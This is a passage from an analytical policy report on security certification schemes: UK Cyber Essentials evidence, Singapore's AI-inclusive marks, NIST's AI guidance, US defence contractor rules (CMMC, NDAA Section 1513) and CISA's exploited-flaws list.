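The evaluation came out in October 2024. On the same day, the minister Feryal Clark put the figure at 92% in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improved security. In February 2026, the UK government's press release *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* used 92% again but dated the claims to "last year". Either the new data happened to give the same percentage, or the government reused an old figure.

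Nobody appears to have published the number of policies or claims behind the 92%, or confirmed that the comparison again used the same policy. If certified firms made only a handful of claims, two or three more could change the percentage considerably.

The government may not have the details either. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary questions, the government was asked how many payouts the scheme's insurance made each year. It replied that it did not hold the information because the insurance was a commercial arrangement between certified organisations and IASME. In December 2025, an MP asked how many organisations that reported incidents had already adopted Cyber Essentials. The minister said the government did not hold that data, and cited the 92% instead (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

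Comparing firms with the same policy removes differences in what the insurance covers, but not in how careful the firms are. The free insurance could also distort the comparison if the calculation includes it. Firms that received cover automatically may forget to claim, and firms that bought a policy may have done so because they expected to need it.

Selection alone produced a gap of 71% in the earlier example of a certificate with no effect. The table works backwards from the 92%.

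| How many fewer claims certified firms would have made anyway | Real effect of the certificate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 71% | 72% |
| 84% | 50% |
| 92% | None |

Selection could explain the whole gap only if uncertified firms were 12.5 times as likely to claim as certified firms would have been without the certificate. That would be a very large difference between firms with the same policy, so the certificate probably prevents some claims. But the true effect could be far below 92%, and the published figures aren't enough to estimate it more precisely.

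IASME could use information it already collects to better test whether certification itself reduces insurance claims. Organisations state their reason for certifying when they apply, and those that certify because a customer demands it are less likely to be unusually careful. If these organisations also made far fewer claims than uncertified firms of the same size and industry, selection would be a less plausible explanation for the difference.

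St James's Place, a British wealth manager, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus. Its cybersecurity director says in the NCSC's brochure that incidents fell by around 80%. Because the company asked the whole network, the fall is less likely to be explained by careful firms choosing to get certified. The brochure does not give the number of incidents or the period covered, and there was no comparison group. St James's Place may also have made other changes at the same time.

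### Bad incidents lead firms to adopt the measures

DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) has followed medium and large businesses, and charities with an income above £1 million, since 2021. Ipsos surveyed 521 businesses and 273 charities for the fifth wave in summer 2025. Thirty percent of the businesses said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, up from 23% a year earlier. Some of them may follow the requirements without having the certificate.

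The survey interviews the same organisations more than once, so it also shows how many lose adherence to security standards. Between their first and second interviews, 31% gained adherence to at least one of the main standards and 20% lost it. A certificate from two years ago is therefore weak evidence of what an organisation does today.

Organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to improve their adherence to all five measures by the next interview, while those with only minor incidents showed no clear change. Because some firms adopt the measures after an attack, a survey of past incidents could find more of them among certified firms even if the certificate worked well. The tendency of careful firms to seek certification biases the comparison in the opposite direction, and it is unclear which bias is larger.

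DSIT wants the survey to show eventually which security practices reduce incidents, but its key findings include no estimate for Cyber Essentials. Of the organisations that reported a harmful incident at the first interview, 34% reported only a harmless one at the second. DSIT suggests that these organisations may have become more resilient or faced a milder attack. Some improvement is also likely by chance after an unusually bad year.

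### How many firms have the certificate

The 2025/2026 breaches survey by DSIT and the Home Office found that 5% of businesses said they held Cyber Essentials, up from 3% a year earlier. Among large businesses, the share rose from 21% to 35%. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which divides the government's certificate counts by the number of businesses with employees, shows slower growth.

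| | Survey: share that say they hold it, 2024/25 to 2025/26 | Records: certificates per 100 businesses, year to June 2025 to year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 3% to 5% | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Small (10 to 49 employees) | 5% to 12% | 6.2 to 7.4 |
| Large (250 or more) | 21% to 35% | 45.6 to 51.6 |

The survey and the records cover slightly different periods, but the records show no sign that the share of small firms with a certificate more than doubled. Part of the survey's increase may be chance, and some respondents may confuse having the measures with having the certificate. For large businesses, the figure is higher in the records than in the survey, at least partly because one organisation can hold several certificates. Growth of about a fifth in a year is the safer estimate for businesses as a whole.

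In the same survey, 24% of businesses reported having all five measures, but only 17% had heard of Cyber Essentials. At least four-fifths of the businesses with the measures therefore had no certificate. Many firms adopt these measures without the scheme, so low take-up does not prove that uncertified firms are unprotected.

Critics think Cyber Essentials reaches too few organisations after a decade. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* calculated in 2024 that fewer than 1% of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate. Most UK businesses have no employees, so it is fairer to measure take-up against 1.4 million, as CyberSmart does. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, told The Record that such low take-up made it hard to know whether the scheme was good value for money. He also worried that the government had offered many incentives but no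 penalties.

### The campaign of February 2026

The government launched a campaign for Cyber Essentials on 17 February 2026 on social media, podcasts, radio and business networks. It targeted small and medium-sized businesses and promoted free half-hour consultations with an approved adviser for firms preparing to certify. The breaches survey had finished in December, so it cannot show whether the campaign worked, but the quarterly certificate counts can at least show whether certification growth sped up.

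Government announcements make the number of certified organisations look larger than it is. In March, DSIT (2026) reported a record 55,995 Cyber Essentials certificates in a year, but this counts organisations with a Plus certificate twice, because they also have a basic one. Only about 42,000 of the certificates were at the basic level.

The next table covers only basic certificates. It compares each half-year with the same months a year earlier because the numbers vary by season. The second period includes almost seven weeks before the campaign began.

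| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All certificates | 22,169 (up 19.5%) | 23,978 (up 19.7%) |
| To firms with fewer than 50 employees | 15,749 (up 21.6%) | 17,028 (up 21.1%) |
| New certificates, excluding renewals | 5,944 (up 28.7%) | 6,458 (up 29.8%) |

More firms got certificates after the campaign began than a year earlier, but growth was almost the same as in the six months before the campaign. New certificates, where a campaign's effect should appear first, grew only about one percentage point faster.

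Other events could explain even that small difference. From January, NHS England contacted technology suppliers about their security and asked some for evidence. On 22 April, the government launched a pledge whose signatories promise to require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains, according to CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026). In the Ministry of Defence's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), its director of cyber defence reports asking all industry partners to reach the lowest level of a defence certificate, which includes Cyber Essentials, by the end of 2026. The requirements for Cyber Essentials also became stricter in April, according to the security company DigitalXRAID, so some firms may have applied early to avoid the new requirements.

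The reasons applicants gave suggest pressure from buyers more than advertising. Applications "to generally improve our security", which a campaign might be expected to encourage, grew by 12% both before and after the launch. Applications required by a commercial contract grew by 12% in the second half of 2025 and by 26% in the first half of 2026.

There is no sign so far that the campaign increased certification, but it may have had an effect that these figures don't show. A small firm may need months to prepare, and the counts stop in June. Some firms may also have adopted the five measures without applying for a certificate.

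### How Singapore added AI

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency offers two certification marks. The Cyber Essentials mark, which is separate from the British scheme, is for organisations with little security expertise, and the Cyber Trust mark is for organisations that depend more heavily on digital systems. The agency's *CSA’s Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust Marks expanded to Include Cloud Security* (2025) announced on 15 April that both would cover AI, cloud services and industrial control systems as well as ordinary computer security.

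The requirements for the simpler mark are in Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Cybersecurity Certification* (2025). They are mainly for users, because the agency assumes that these organisations buy AI services and do not train their own models. Suppose a firm with 20 employees uses a chatbot to draft letters and includes AI in its certificate. It has to:

- list every AI tool it uses, including free ones;
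- list which sets of important business data go into the main tools and come out of them;
- judge what harm a leak of that data could do, and control what staff enter;
- check inputs for manipulation, and outputs for manipulation and invented content.

The first requirement is meant to uncover "shadow AI", which is AI tools that employees use without approval. This is a sensible place to start, since a firm cannot protect its data without knowing where staff are sending it.

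The firm first assesses itself, and then an assessor from an independent certification body examines its documents and other evidence. The firm must meet every requirement to get the certificate, which lasts two years. An assessor can easily check that a list of AI tools exists, but it is harder to check that the list is complete, because employees may not have admitted to using a chatbot on their own phones.

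Assessors for the Cyber Trust mark review documents and check whether security measures are in place and effective. The mark has five tiers, and organisations choose one by working through risk scenarios. In one scenario, an attacker uses prompt injection to manipulate a language model. The certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Certification for the Cyber Trust mark*.

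AI is optional in the simpler mark. An applicant chooses at least one of the four areas and can restrict the certificate to one department or location. A customer who sees the mark therefore has to read the certificate's scope to find out whether anyone checked the firm's use of AI. According to the document, the simpler mark is not intended to certify products. An AI developer can apply, and the agency suggests including product development in the scope, but the mark certifies the developer's practices, not the security of its model.

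Subsidies make the marks cheaper for small firms. The agency pays up to 70% of the cost of consultants who help eligible firms meet the Cyber Essentials mark's requirements. It also reduces the Cyber Trust mark's certification fee for small and medium-sized firms and non-profits certifying for the first time. The reduction is S$1,375 to S$2,250 for ordinary computer security, depending on the number of devices, plus S$225 or S$450 for each further area, such as AI. The offer runs until February 2028.

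Companies can choose from 13 certification bodies listed by the agency, which has approved 12 of them for AI security. The agency does not appear to publish how many firms hold either mark, or how many have included AI in their certification. According to Louhaidia's *Singapore Cyber Essentials 2025*, fewer than 500 of 300,000 companies, or less than 0.2%, hold the Cyber Essentials mark. But the guide encourages IT companies to sell certification services, and a low figure supports that pitch, so the number needs confirmation from the agency.

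When Singapore expanded the marks, the agency was considering whether to require organisations with access to sensitive data to hold one before they could get a licence or bid for government contracts. The British figures suggest that such a requirement would raise the number of certificates more than a subsidy or a campaign would. It would improve AI security only if the certificate had to cover AI.

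### The UK decided to start with the assessors

The UK has not added AI to Cyber Essentials in a comparable way. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) instead deals with the companies that check AI systems for others. Their work covers fairness and reliability as well as security. The roadmap considers three ways to ensure that these companies do good work. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) describes them for accountants.

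| Option | What someone would check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The person doing the assessment | Few suitable courses and qualifications exist yet |
| Process certification | One of the company's methods, such as its performance tests | Expensive, and AI may change faster than the rules |
| Accreditation | The assessment company | Few technical standards to accredit it against |

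DSIT chose to begin by certifying individuals. According to Tech Monitor, it rejected certifying processes for now because it expected this to be complex, slow and costly, and it did not consider accreditation workable yet. Both remain longer-term goals, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The government also thought it was too early for a formal register of AI assessors.

*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, June 2026) reported the launch of a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors within a year. The consortium will also work out what information assessors need from their clients. These could later form the basis of a professional certificate.

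This order makes sense, because a certificate is of little use if the assessor does not know how to test a model. But none of the three options would certify an AI system itself. A hospital choosing a chatbot might learn that a qualified person had examined it, but would still need to know what that person tested and found. The European standard for AI security, EN 304 223, could supply the requirements for such a certificate, but it still lacks a published method for assessing compliance.

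### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of rules, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage AI risks. Auditors look for evidence such as model documentation, impact assessments and controls on how models are developed and used, according to The Compliance Atlas (2026), a personal reference site. The site dates the first certificates to 2024 and describes auditors as still working out what evidence to ask for.

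Security risks can be among those the organisation manages, but the certificate does not mean that its models withstand attack. A developer could have a thorough procedure for recording and reviewing the risk of prompt injection, decide to accept the risk, and still get certified. A buyer would learn that somebody had considered the problem, which is useful but much less informative than a test.

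ISO 27001, the older equivalent for information security, is a reason for caution because organisations with a certified management system can still have gaps in basic protection. The Cyber Essentials evaluation surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five basic measures, though the sample is small.

A certificate's value also depends on who issues it. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing a way to accredit the companies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation makes certifiers less likely to pass everyone who pays, but the audit still checks procedures and does not test the model itself.

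### No results yet for AI certificates

There appears to be no published evidence on whether AI developers or users certified under Singapore's marks or ISO/IEC 42001 suffer fewer attacks. The first evidence may come from insurance data, since the Cyber Trust mark can bring a discount on insurance. A simple comparison of claims would have the same weakness as the British 92% figure.

Singapore could get better evidence from its subsidies. If more firms applied for help with AI security than the agency could fund in a year, it could choose among them by lottery and help the rest a year later. Before the second group got help, assessors could visit both groups and count the unapproved AI tools and the cases of business data being entered into public chatbots. The results would show whether the subsidised help changed what firms did, and the agency would not have to wait for enough attacks to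 compare.

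## US federal guidance and defence purchasing rules

In the UK, Cyber Essentials certification seems to have spread more because buyers demand it than because of advertising. The US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, buys far more than most customers. In December 2025, Congress ordered it to put AI security requirements into its contracts and to draw on guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, but NIST has not finished most of its AI security guidance. The department has also suspended its plan to have outside assessors check contractors' ordinary computer security. Most contractors therefore still assess themselves, as they did when government auditors found them failing to meet contract requirements.

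### NIST drafts its guidance in public

NIST cannot force private firms to follow its AI guidance, so it depends on their agreement. It publishes early drafts, holds workshops and revises the text after public comment.

NIST's main document on AI security is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes for any organisation, to AI. The preliminary draft, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI security, meaning the protection of AI systems, along with two other subjects: using AI to defend computer networks and resisting attacks that criminals carry out with AI.

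NIST began with a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and ran three working sessions in August and September. It published the preliminary draft on 16 December and took comments until 30 January 2026. It also held a second workshop on 14 January and three online sessions in the spring (NIST, 2026). According to the roadmap in *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST still has to hold a third workshop and publish an initial public draft, and perhaps a second, before the final version.

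This process lets practitioners catch mistakes before anyone relies on the text, but it is slow. Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026), the full report on the April 2025 workshop, came out 16 months after the event, whereas OpenClaw spread around the world in a few weeks.

NIST also asked reviewers how they expected the Profile to influence their practices. Their answers may help NIST revise the text, but they are predictions, and NIST would have to ask again later to learn whether practices had changed.

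### How a general control becomes advice about AI

NIST's control overlays are more practical. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists security controls, which are safeguards such as limiting access or keeping logs. Federal agencies have to use it, and many firms choose to. An overlay adapts the controls to a particular technology or situation, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. NIST does not require anyone to use the AI overlays.

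The project assumes that AI needs much the same protection as other software. At the January workshop, Victoria Pillitteri of NIST described AI systems as "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. If that is right, a firm that already uses the catalogue only has to learn the measures specific to AI.

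NIST plans overlays for five uses: adapting and using generative AI, using predictive AI, using a single agent, using several agents together, and developing AI. The predictive AI overlay is furthest along. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) describes two business uses of predictive AI: predicting when machinery will fail, and recruitment. In the recruitment example, a firm's model scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and makes the first selection. The firm updates the model after it has interviewed and hired people.

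One control, AC-06 (least privilege), requires an organisation to give people and programs only the access they need for their work. For predictive AI, NIST says this applies to models, data pipelines and AI agents as well as employees. It suggests giving separate identities to the pipeline that trains the model, the service that makes the predictions and the agents that monitor the model, and limiting service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computers.

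In the recruitment example, the CV-scoring service could have permission to read new applications but not to change the records of past hires, which the model learns from. An attacker who took over the service with a malicious CV file could distort today's scores, but could not use the service to poison the next version of the model.

Another control, RA-05, requires organisations to scan for known weaknesses but leaves the frequency blank. For predictive AI, NIST proposes scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses according to its risks. A firm that made major changes to its recruitment model after each hiring round would scan it each time, even if the next regular scan was months away.

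Both changes are less strict than they may sound. The outline works through 11 controls, and NIST left the wording of every requirement unchanged. It added explanation to each and filled in a blank for only one, RA-05. Organisations are only advised to "consider" separate identities, so a firm that considered them and decided against them would still have followed the guidance. NIST may be firmer in later drafts, since it lists 48 more controls that it might include.

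The overlays also assume that an organisation has already put in place NIST's "moderate" set of nearly 300 controls. That suits a federal agency or a bank, but a firm with 20 employees and an AI recruitment model would have to do most of its work before it reached the controls specific to AI. NIST has asked reviewers whether the assumption is sensible.

The outline suggests checking incoming data for hidden commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This can work for a model that forecasts machine failures from sensor readings, because a command looks nothing like a temperature. The advice would be dangerous if NIST reused it for language models, because it would mean treating prompt injection like SQL injection, the mistake the NCSC warned about.

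### What is final, and why "AI" became "SI"

| Document | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 | Taxonomy of attacks on AI | Final since March 2025 |
| SP 2400-102 | New taxonomy, focused on attacks on agents | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |
| Cyber AI Profile | Security priorities for organisations | Preliminary draft from December 2025 |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Adapted controls | Annotated outline from January 2026 |
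| Overlays for generative AI, developers and agents | Adapted controls | Planned |

NIST has finished only one of these documents. It describes attacks and ways to reduce the harm they cause, which is useful background, but firms cannot use it as a checklist.

NIST planned to issue public drafts of the predictive overlay and an introductory volume between April and June 2026. When NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, the newest text listed was still the January outline. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The volume for developers is planned as the fourth of five, although developers are mainly responsible for preventing data poisoning and theft of weights.

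The October update also renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" (COSIS). NIST changed the name because the executive order of 29 September made "super intelligence" (SI) the federal term for AI. Documents that NIST had already issued keep the old name, but the taxonomy draft that NIST (2026) announced on 9 November uses the new one.

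The change affects only the wording, and no control became stricter or looser. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but in these documents the term also covers a model that sorts CVs. The main consequence is that anyone looking for federal guidance now has to search under both names. NIST's catalogue also already used "SI" to label its "System and Information Integrity" controls, so SI-04 is a rule about monitoring any computer system and has nothing to do with super intelligence.

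### Practitioners wanted detail that would not go out of date

Attendees at the January workshop supported the Profile and thought it filled a gap, according to NIST. They asked for worked examples, especially about agents, and for practical help that smaller organisations could use. They also found AI systems hard to test, and had not settled who should be accountable when an AI system's security fails.

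But participants also asked NIST not to be too specific, because detailed guidelines would soon be outdated. The UK government faced the same conflict with its code of practice and moved the detail into a separate guide. NIST could similarly put general priorities in the Profile and detailed instructions in the overlays. This would help only if NIST could revise the overlays much faster than it is writing them.

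NIST did not say how many participants held each of these views, and people who attend a NIST workshop probably know its frameworks better than most. They were also discussing a draft. The later report on the event, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026), lists similar themes, including the need for consistent terms and a text that stays stable.

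The draft's ranking of security measures also confused commenters. NIST had given each measure one of three priority levels, and in April it discussed whether to refine the levels, add a fourth, replace the system or drop it. It used the example of giving AI systems their own identities and logins so that an organisation can trace what each system did.

Giving an AI agent its own login was priority 1 for protecting AI under the existing levels. A proposed replacement labelled it "Minimal", because the new scale would show how far AI security differs from ordinary security. Both labels can be right, since the measure may be urgent and also no different from giving a login to any other program. But a busy manager who saw "Minimal" might well leave it for later.

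### Thousands of recommendations, many of them the same

A firm that wants to protect its AI can choose from many documents besides NIST's, such as the joint guidelines that British and American agencies published in 2023. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports and reduced them to 258 by merging those that overlapped.

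That is an average of about 27 original recommendations for each one that remained. A firm therefore has less to do than it might expect from the number of documents. It can keep one list of its security measures and note which documents include each one, so that it doesn't start again whenever a customer mentions a new framework.

Following only one document would leave gaps, however. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"*, an organisation would need at least seven frameworks to cover roughly the same ground as CSET's merged list. That list includes safety, privacy and general management as well as security. CSET gives each recommendation an "AI score" to show where AI guidance adds to existing practice, which should help a firm with good ordinary security find what is new.

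Even 258 recommendations are too many for a small firm to adopt at once. CSET suggests giving priority to those that were most prominent in the original documents. This is a reasonable way to start, but prominence reflects agreement among people who write guidance, and they often copy from each other. ETSI's standard repeats the UK code almost word for word, so counting both would count the same opinion twice. A measure could also be widely recommended without anyone having tested whether it prevents attacks.

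The merged list also has no official standing, so a customer who requires a particular standard will check the firm against that standard's wording. Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the time, money and expertise to sort through the guidance. For a defence supplier, a contract could at least settle which requirements matter.

### Congress orders AI security rules for defence contracts

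U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and then to change the department's purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The section is part of the yearly defence policy law and took effect on 18 December 2025.

The section covers an AI system and its source code, model weights, training data, details of the methods used, and the software that tests whether the system can be trusted. It applies to any organisation that has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a system, so it covers a cloud company that stores the weights as well as the company that trained the model. A shipbuilder that uses a chatbot to draft its own reports does not appear to be covered, because the department has not acquired the chatbot.

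The definition does not mention subcontractors. If a developer with a defence contract kept its weights with a hosting company that had no agreement with the department, Section 1513 would not directly bind the host. The department could fix this by requiring contractors to pass the requirements on to their suppliers, as it does with other security rules. The break-in at Fireworks AI through an outside cloud provider is a good reason to do so.

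The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, data poisoning, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. Protection must match the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. This is a far clearer target than the "appropriately secure environment" that AI companies promised the White House in 2023.

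Congress also wanted to limit the burden. The department must fit its requirements to each contractor's work and weigh the benefit of better security against any slowing of AI development. Its plan must also include ways to measure progress and effectiveness. The UK government published no such plan for its code of practice.

The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the purchasing rules. The department only had to send Congress a status report by 16 June 2026. There is no sign that it has published the framework since, so the section does not yet appear to have changed what any contractor must do.

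Section 1512 of the same law requires a security policy for all AI used within the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted that the department's review of its current practices was due by 31 August.

A Senate bill from October 2026 would go further by having the secretary create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The voluntary guidance would be weaker than Section 1513, which requires the department to make its framework binding on contractors.

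### What happened when contractors assessed themselves

Congress told the department to build the AI framework as an extension of its existing security schemes where feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) as one of them. CMMC is meant to check whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. It covers security in general, not AI specifically, but its history is the best available evidence of what might happen to the AI rules.

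Defence contractors that handle such information have had to meet a list of 110 NIST requirements since the end of 2017. At first, the department mostly trusted them to comply. A firm accepted the security clause when it signed the contract, and usually nobody inspected it afterwards.

In July 2019, the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently doing what the clause required. The auditors examined a small group of contractors and found weak passwords, missing two-step verification and unfixed known flaws. They also found that the department's contracting offices did not check a firm's security before awarding a contract. The auditors had not chosen the contractors at random, so their findings do not show what share of all contractors had these problems.

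From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves against the 110 requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110, and report the result. The scores were more precise than earlier claims but could still be wrong. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and later paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

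MORSECORP was an extreme case that came to court, and most self-assessments are probably much closer to the truth. But the department could not have told from the reported number that anything was wrong.

An honest firm may still score itself too highly by reading a vague requirement generously when a contract depends on the answer. The law firm Freshfields writes that defence contractors accepted earlier security terms without investing enough to understand and comply with them. It also thinks those who did invest early gained an advantage over competitors, and expects the same to happen with AI.

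CMMC was meant to solve the problem by sending outside assessors to most contractors that handle sensitive information. Those with less sensitive work would still assess themselves. Crowell & Moring traces the scheme to the defence policy law for fiscal 2020 and notes that the department completed the rules only in autumn 2025. Many contractors were still unprepared, although the 110 requirements had applied to them for almost eight years.

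### The department suspends the outside checks

The department introduced CMMC in phases. Phase 1 began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have required certification by an outside assessor for many contracts from 10 November 2026.

On 13 July, four months before that date, the department's chief information officer suspended Phase 2. A Department of War (2026) purchasing memo lists the suspension among the reasons for changing the department's contract rules. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported that the department would keep self-assessments but not require the outside certificates it had planned. The decision followed concerns about the burden on small contractors, according to Singsit (2026) in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*.

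Contractors still have security duties. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported in late August that Phase 1 self-assessments were continuing. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains that even firms at the lowest level must record their CMMC status in a government database and affirm every year that they comply. A false affirmation can lead to a large settlement, as it did for MORSECORP. This gives contractors a reason to be honest, but the government usually has to discover the falsehood first, and an attacker may already have the drawings by then.

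In September, the department was still reading contractors' suggestions for reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). By late October, its task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

*Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that a Florida assessment firm had sued over the suspension, arguing that the department bypassed the public process for changing rules. The firm has an obvious financial interest in bringing the assessments back, but companies like it had also hired and trained staff because the government said the work was coming. If the government often reverses such rules, fewer firms will prepare for the next one, including any for AI.

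Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the department also suspended the program because businesses were having trouble meeting the standards that already applied. If so, it stopped the checks partly because too many firms might have failed them. The department could not easily replace thousands of suppliers in a few months, so it would have had a practical reason to allow more time. The firms' difficulties would also be strong evidence that self-assessment had not been working.

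### Do the rules drive out small suppliers?

The main objection to outside certification is that small firms cannot afford it. In its 2024 rule for the programme, the department estimated that about 76,600 organisations would eventually need an outside assessment at CMMC's middle level, and that nearly three-quarters of them were small. It put the cost over three years, including yearly affirmations, at about $105,000 for a small organisation and about $118,000 for a larger one. It is unclear how many firms had passed before the suspension.

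The cost of an assessment hardly depends on a firm's size, so it burdens the smallest firms most. Suppose a machine shop sells the department $200,000 worth of parts a year and makes a $20,000 profit on them. An assessment would cost it about $35,000 a year, so it would do better to stop selling to the department unless it could raise its prices. A firm that makes a $500,000 yearly profit on defence work would lose 7% of that profit and would probably stay. If many small shops left, the department would have fewer suppliers and might pay more.

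In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department who helped to create CMMC, argues against loosening the standard. There are good reasons for that position. Attackers can steal a weapon's design from a small supplier as well as from a large one, and the theft harms the whole programme. Contractors had also already agreed to meet the requirements, which is why the department left the cost of meeting them out of its estimate. If a firm finds certification ruinously expensive because it first has to fix its security, it has been selling to the department without meeting the terms it agreed to.

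This reply is convincing about the cost of the security measures but not about the cost of the assessment, because a small firm that has met all 110 requirements since 2017 still has to pay an assessor to confirm it. Subsidies would help, as would cheaper assessments for firms that hold little sensitive information.

There is also little evidence of how many firms would leave. When the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill, it wanted a report on how small businesses were coping with CMMC (Friedman, 2025, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*). A simple count of suppliers would be misleading, because the number of small businesses with defence contracts fell by 43% between fiscal 2011 and 2020, before CMMC applied to them, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A better test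 would compare small suppliers that need an outside certificate with similar ones that may assess themselves.

Random checks would cost far less than assessing everyone. If the department paid assessors to visit 1,500 of the 76,600 organisations each year, chosen at random, each organisation would have about a 2% chance of a visit. Even then, a heavy penalty for a badly inflated score could make firms more careful. The department would also learn how far self-assessments generally differ from outside ones, which it cannot learn from the 2019 audit or the MORSECORP case.

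The decision on CMMC will probably affect the AI rules. If the department extends a scheme based on self-assessment, an AI developer could end up scoring its own protection of model weights. NIST has not yet published draft controls for developers. But Section 1513 calls for the strictest protection only for the most capable systems. Few companies build these systems, and most are very large, so the department could send assessors to all of them without driving small manufacturers out of defence work.

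## The US list of exploited flaws: an order to some, advice to others

Since 2021, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has kept a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to use. Federal civilian agencies must repair these flaws by a deadline, while everyone else is only advised to. Comparing the two groups is therefore a good way to test whether an order achieves more than advice. The agencies repair listed flaws sooner than others do, though part of the gap probably has other causes. This evidence concerns security in general, and nobody seems to have published repair times for listed flaws in AI software.

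### How a flaw gets on the list

The list is called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It is meant to help organisations choose which flaws to repair first, since attackers have used fewer than 4% of those publicly known, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the list. An unofficial tracker, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, counted 1,814 listed flaws in early December 2026.

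To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number (the standard identifier for a known flaw), reliable evidence that an attacker has used it, and a clear remedy, such as an update. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a failed attack counts as evidence, even if the target was a decoy, but a researcher's demonstration code does not.

The third condition excludes much of AI security. No update removes prompt injection or data poisoning in general, so CISA can't list them. It can still list ordinary programming errors in software used to build or run AI systems.

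CISA also lists flaws too late to stop the fastest attacks. It wrote in the directive that attackers had used half of the exploited flaws within two days of disclosure. *The KEV gap* (2026), by the security company Barracuda, found that the newer flaws among those CISA had listed since 2023 took a median of nine days from publication to listing. The two figures cover different flaws, but even an agency that meets every deadline will often be exposed for a while.

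### A new order replaced the one from 2021

Under the 2021 directive, agencies had two weeks to fix most listed flaws and six months to fix those with CVE numbers from before 2021. In 2022, CISA changed the usual deadline to three weeks. Federal law requires civilian agencies to follow these directives, which do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

CISA granted no waivers, so an agency that couldn't update a machine had to take it off the network. But SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline. The pressure to comply came from having to report progress to CISA, which sent a yearly summary to senior officials.

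That directive no longer stands. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced it and an older one with BOD 26-04, as Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reported. The list remains, but the deadline now depends on the four questions in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026):

- Can people outside the agency reach the machine?
- Is the flaw on the list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
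- Would the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

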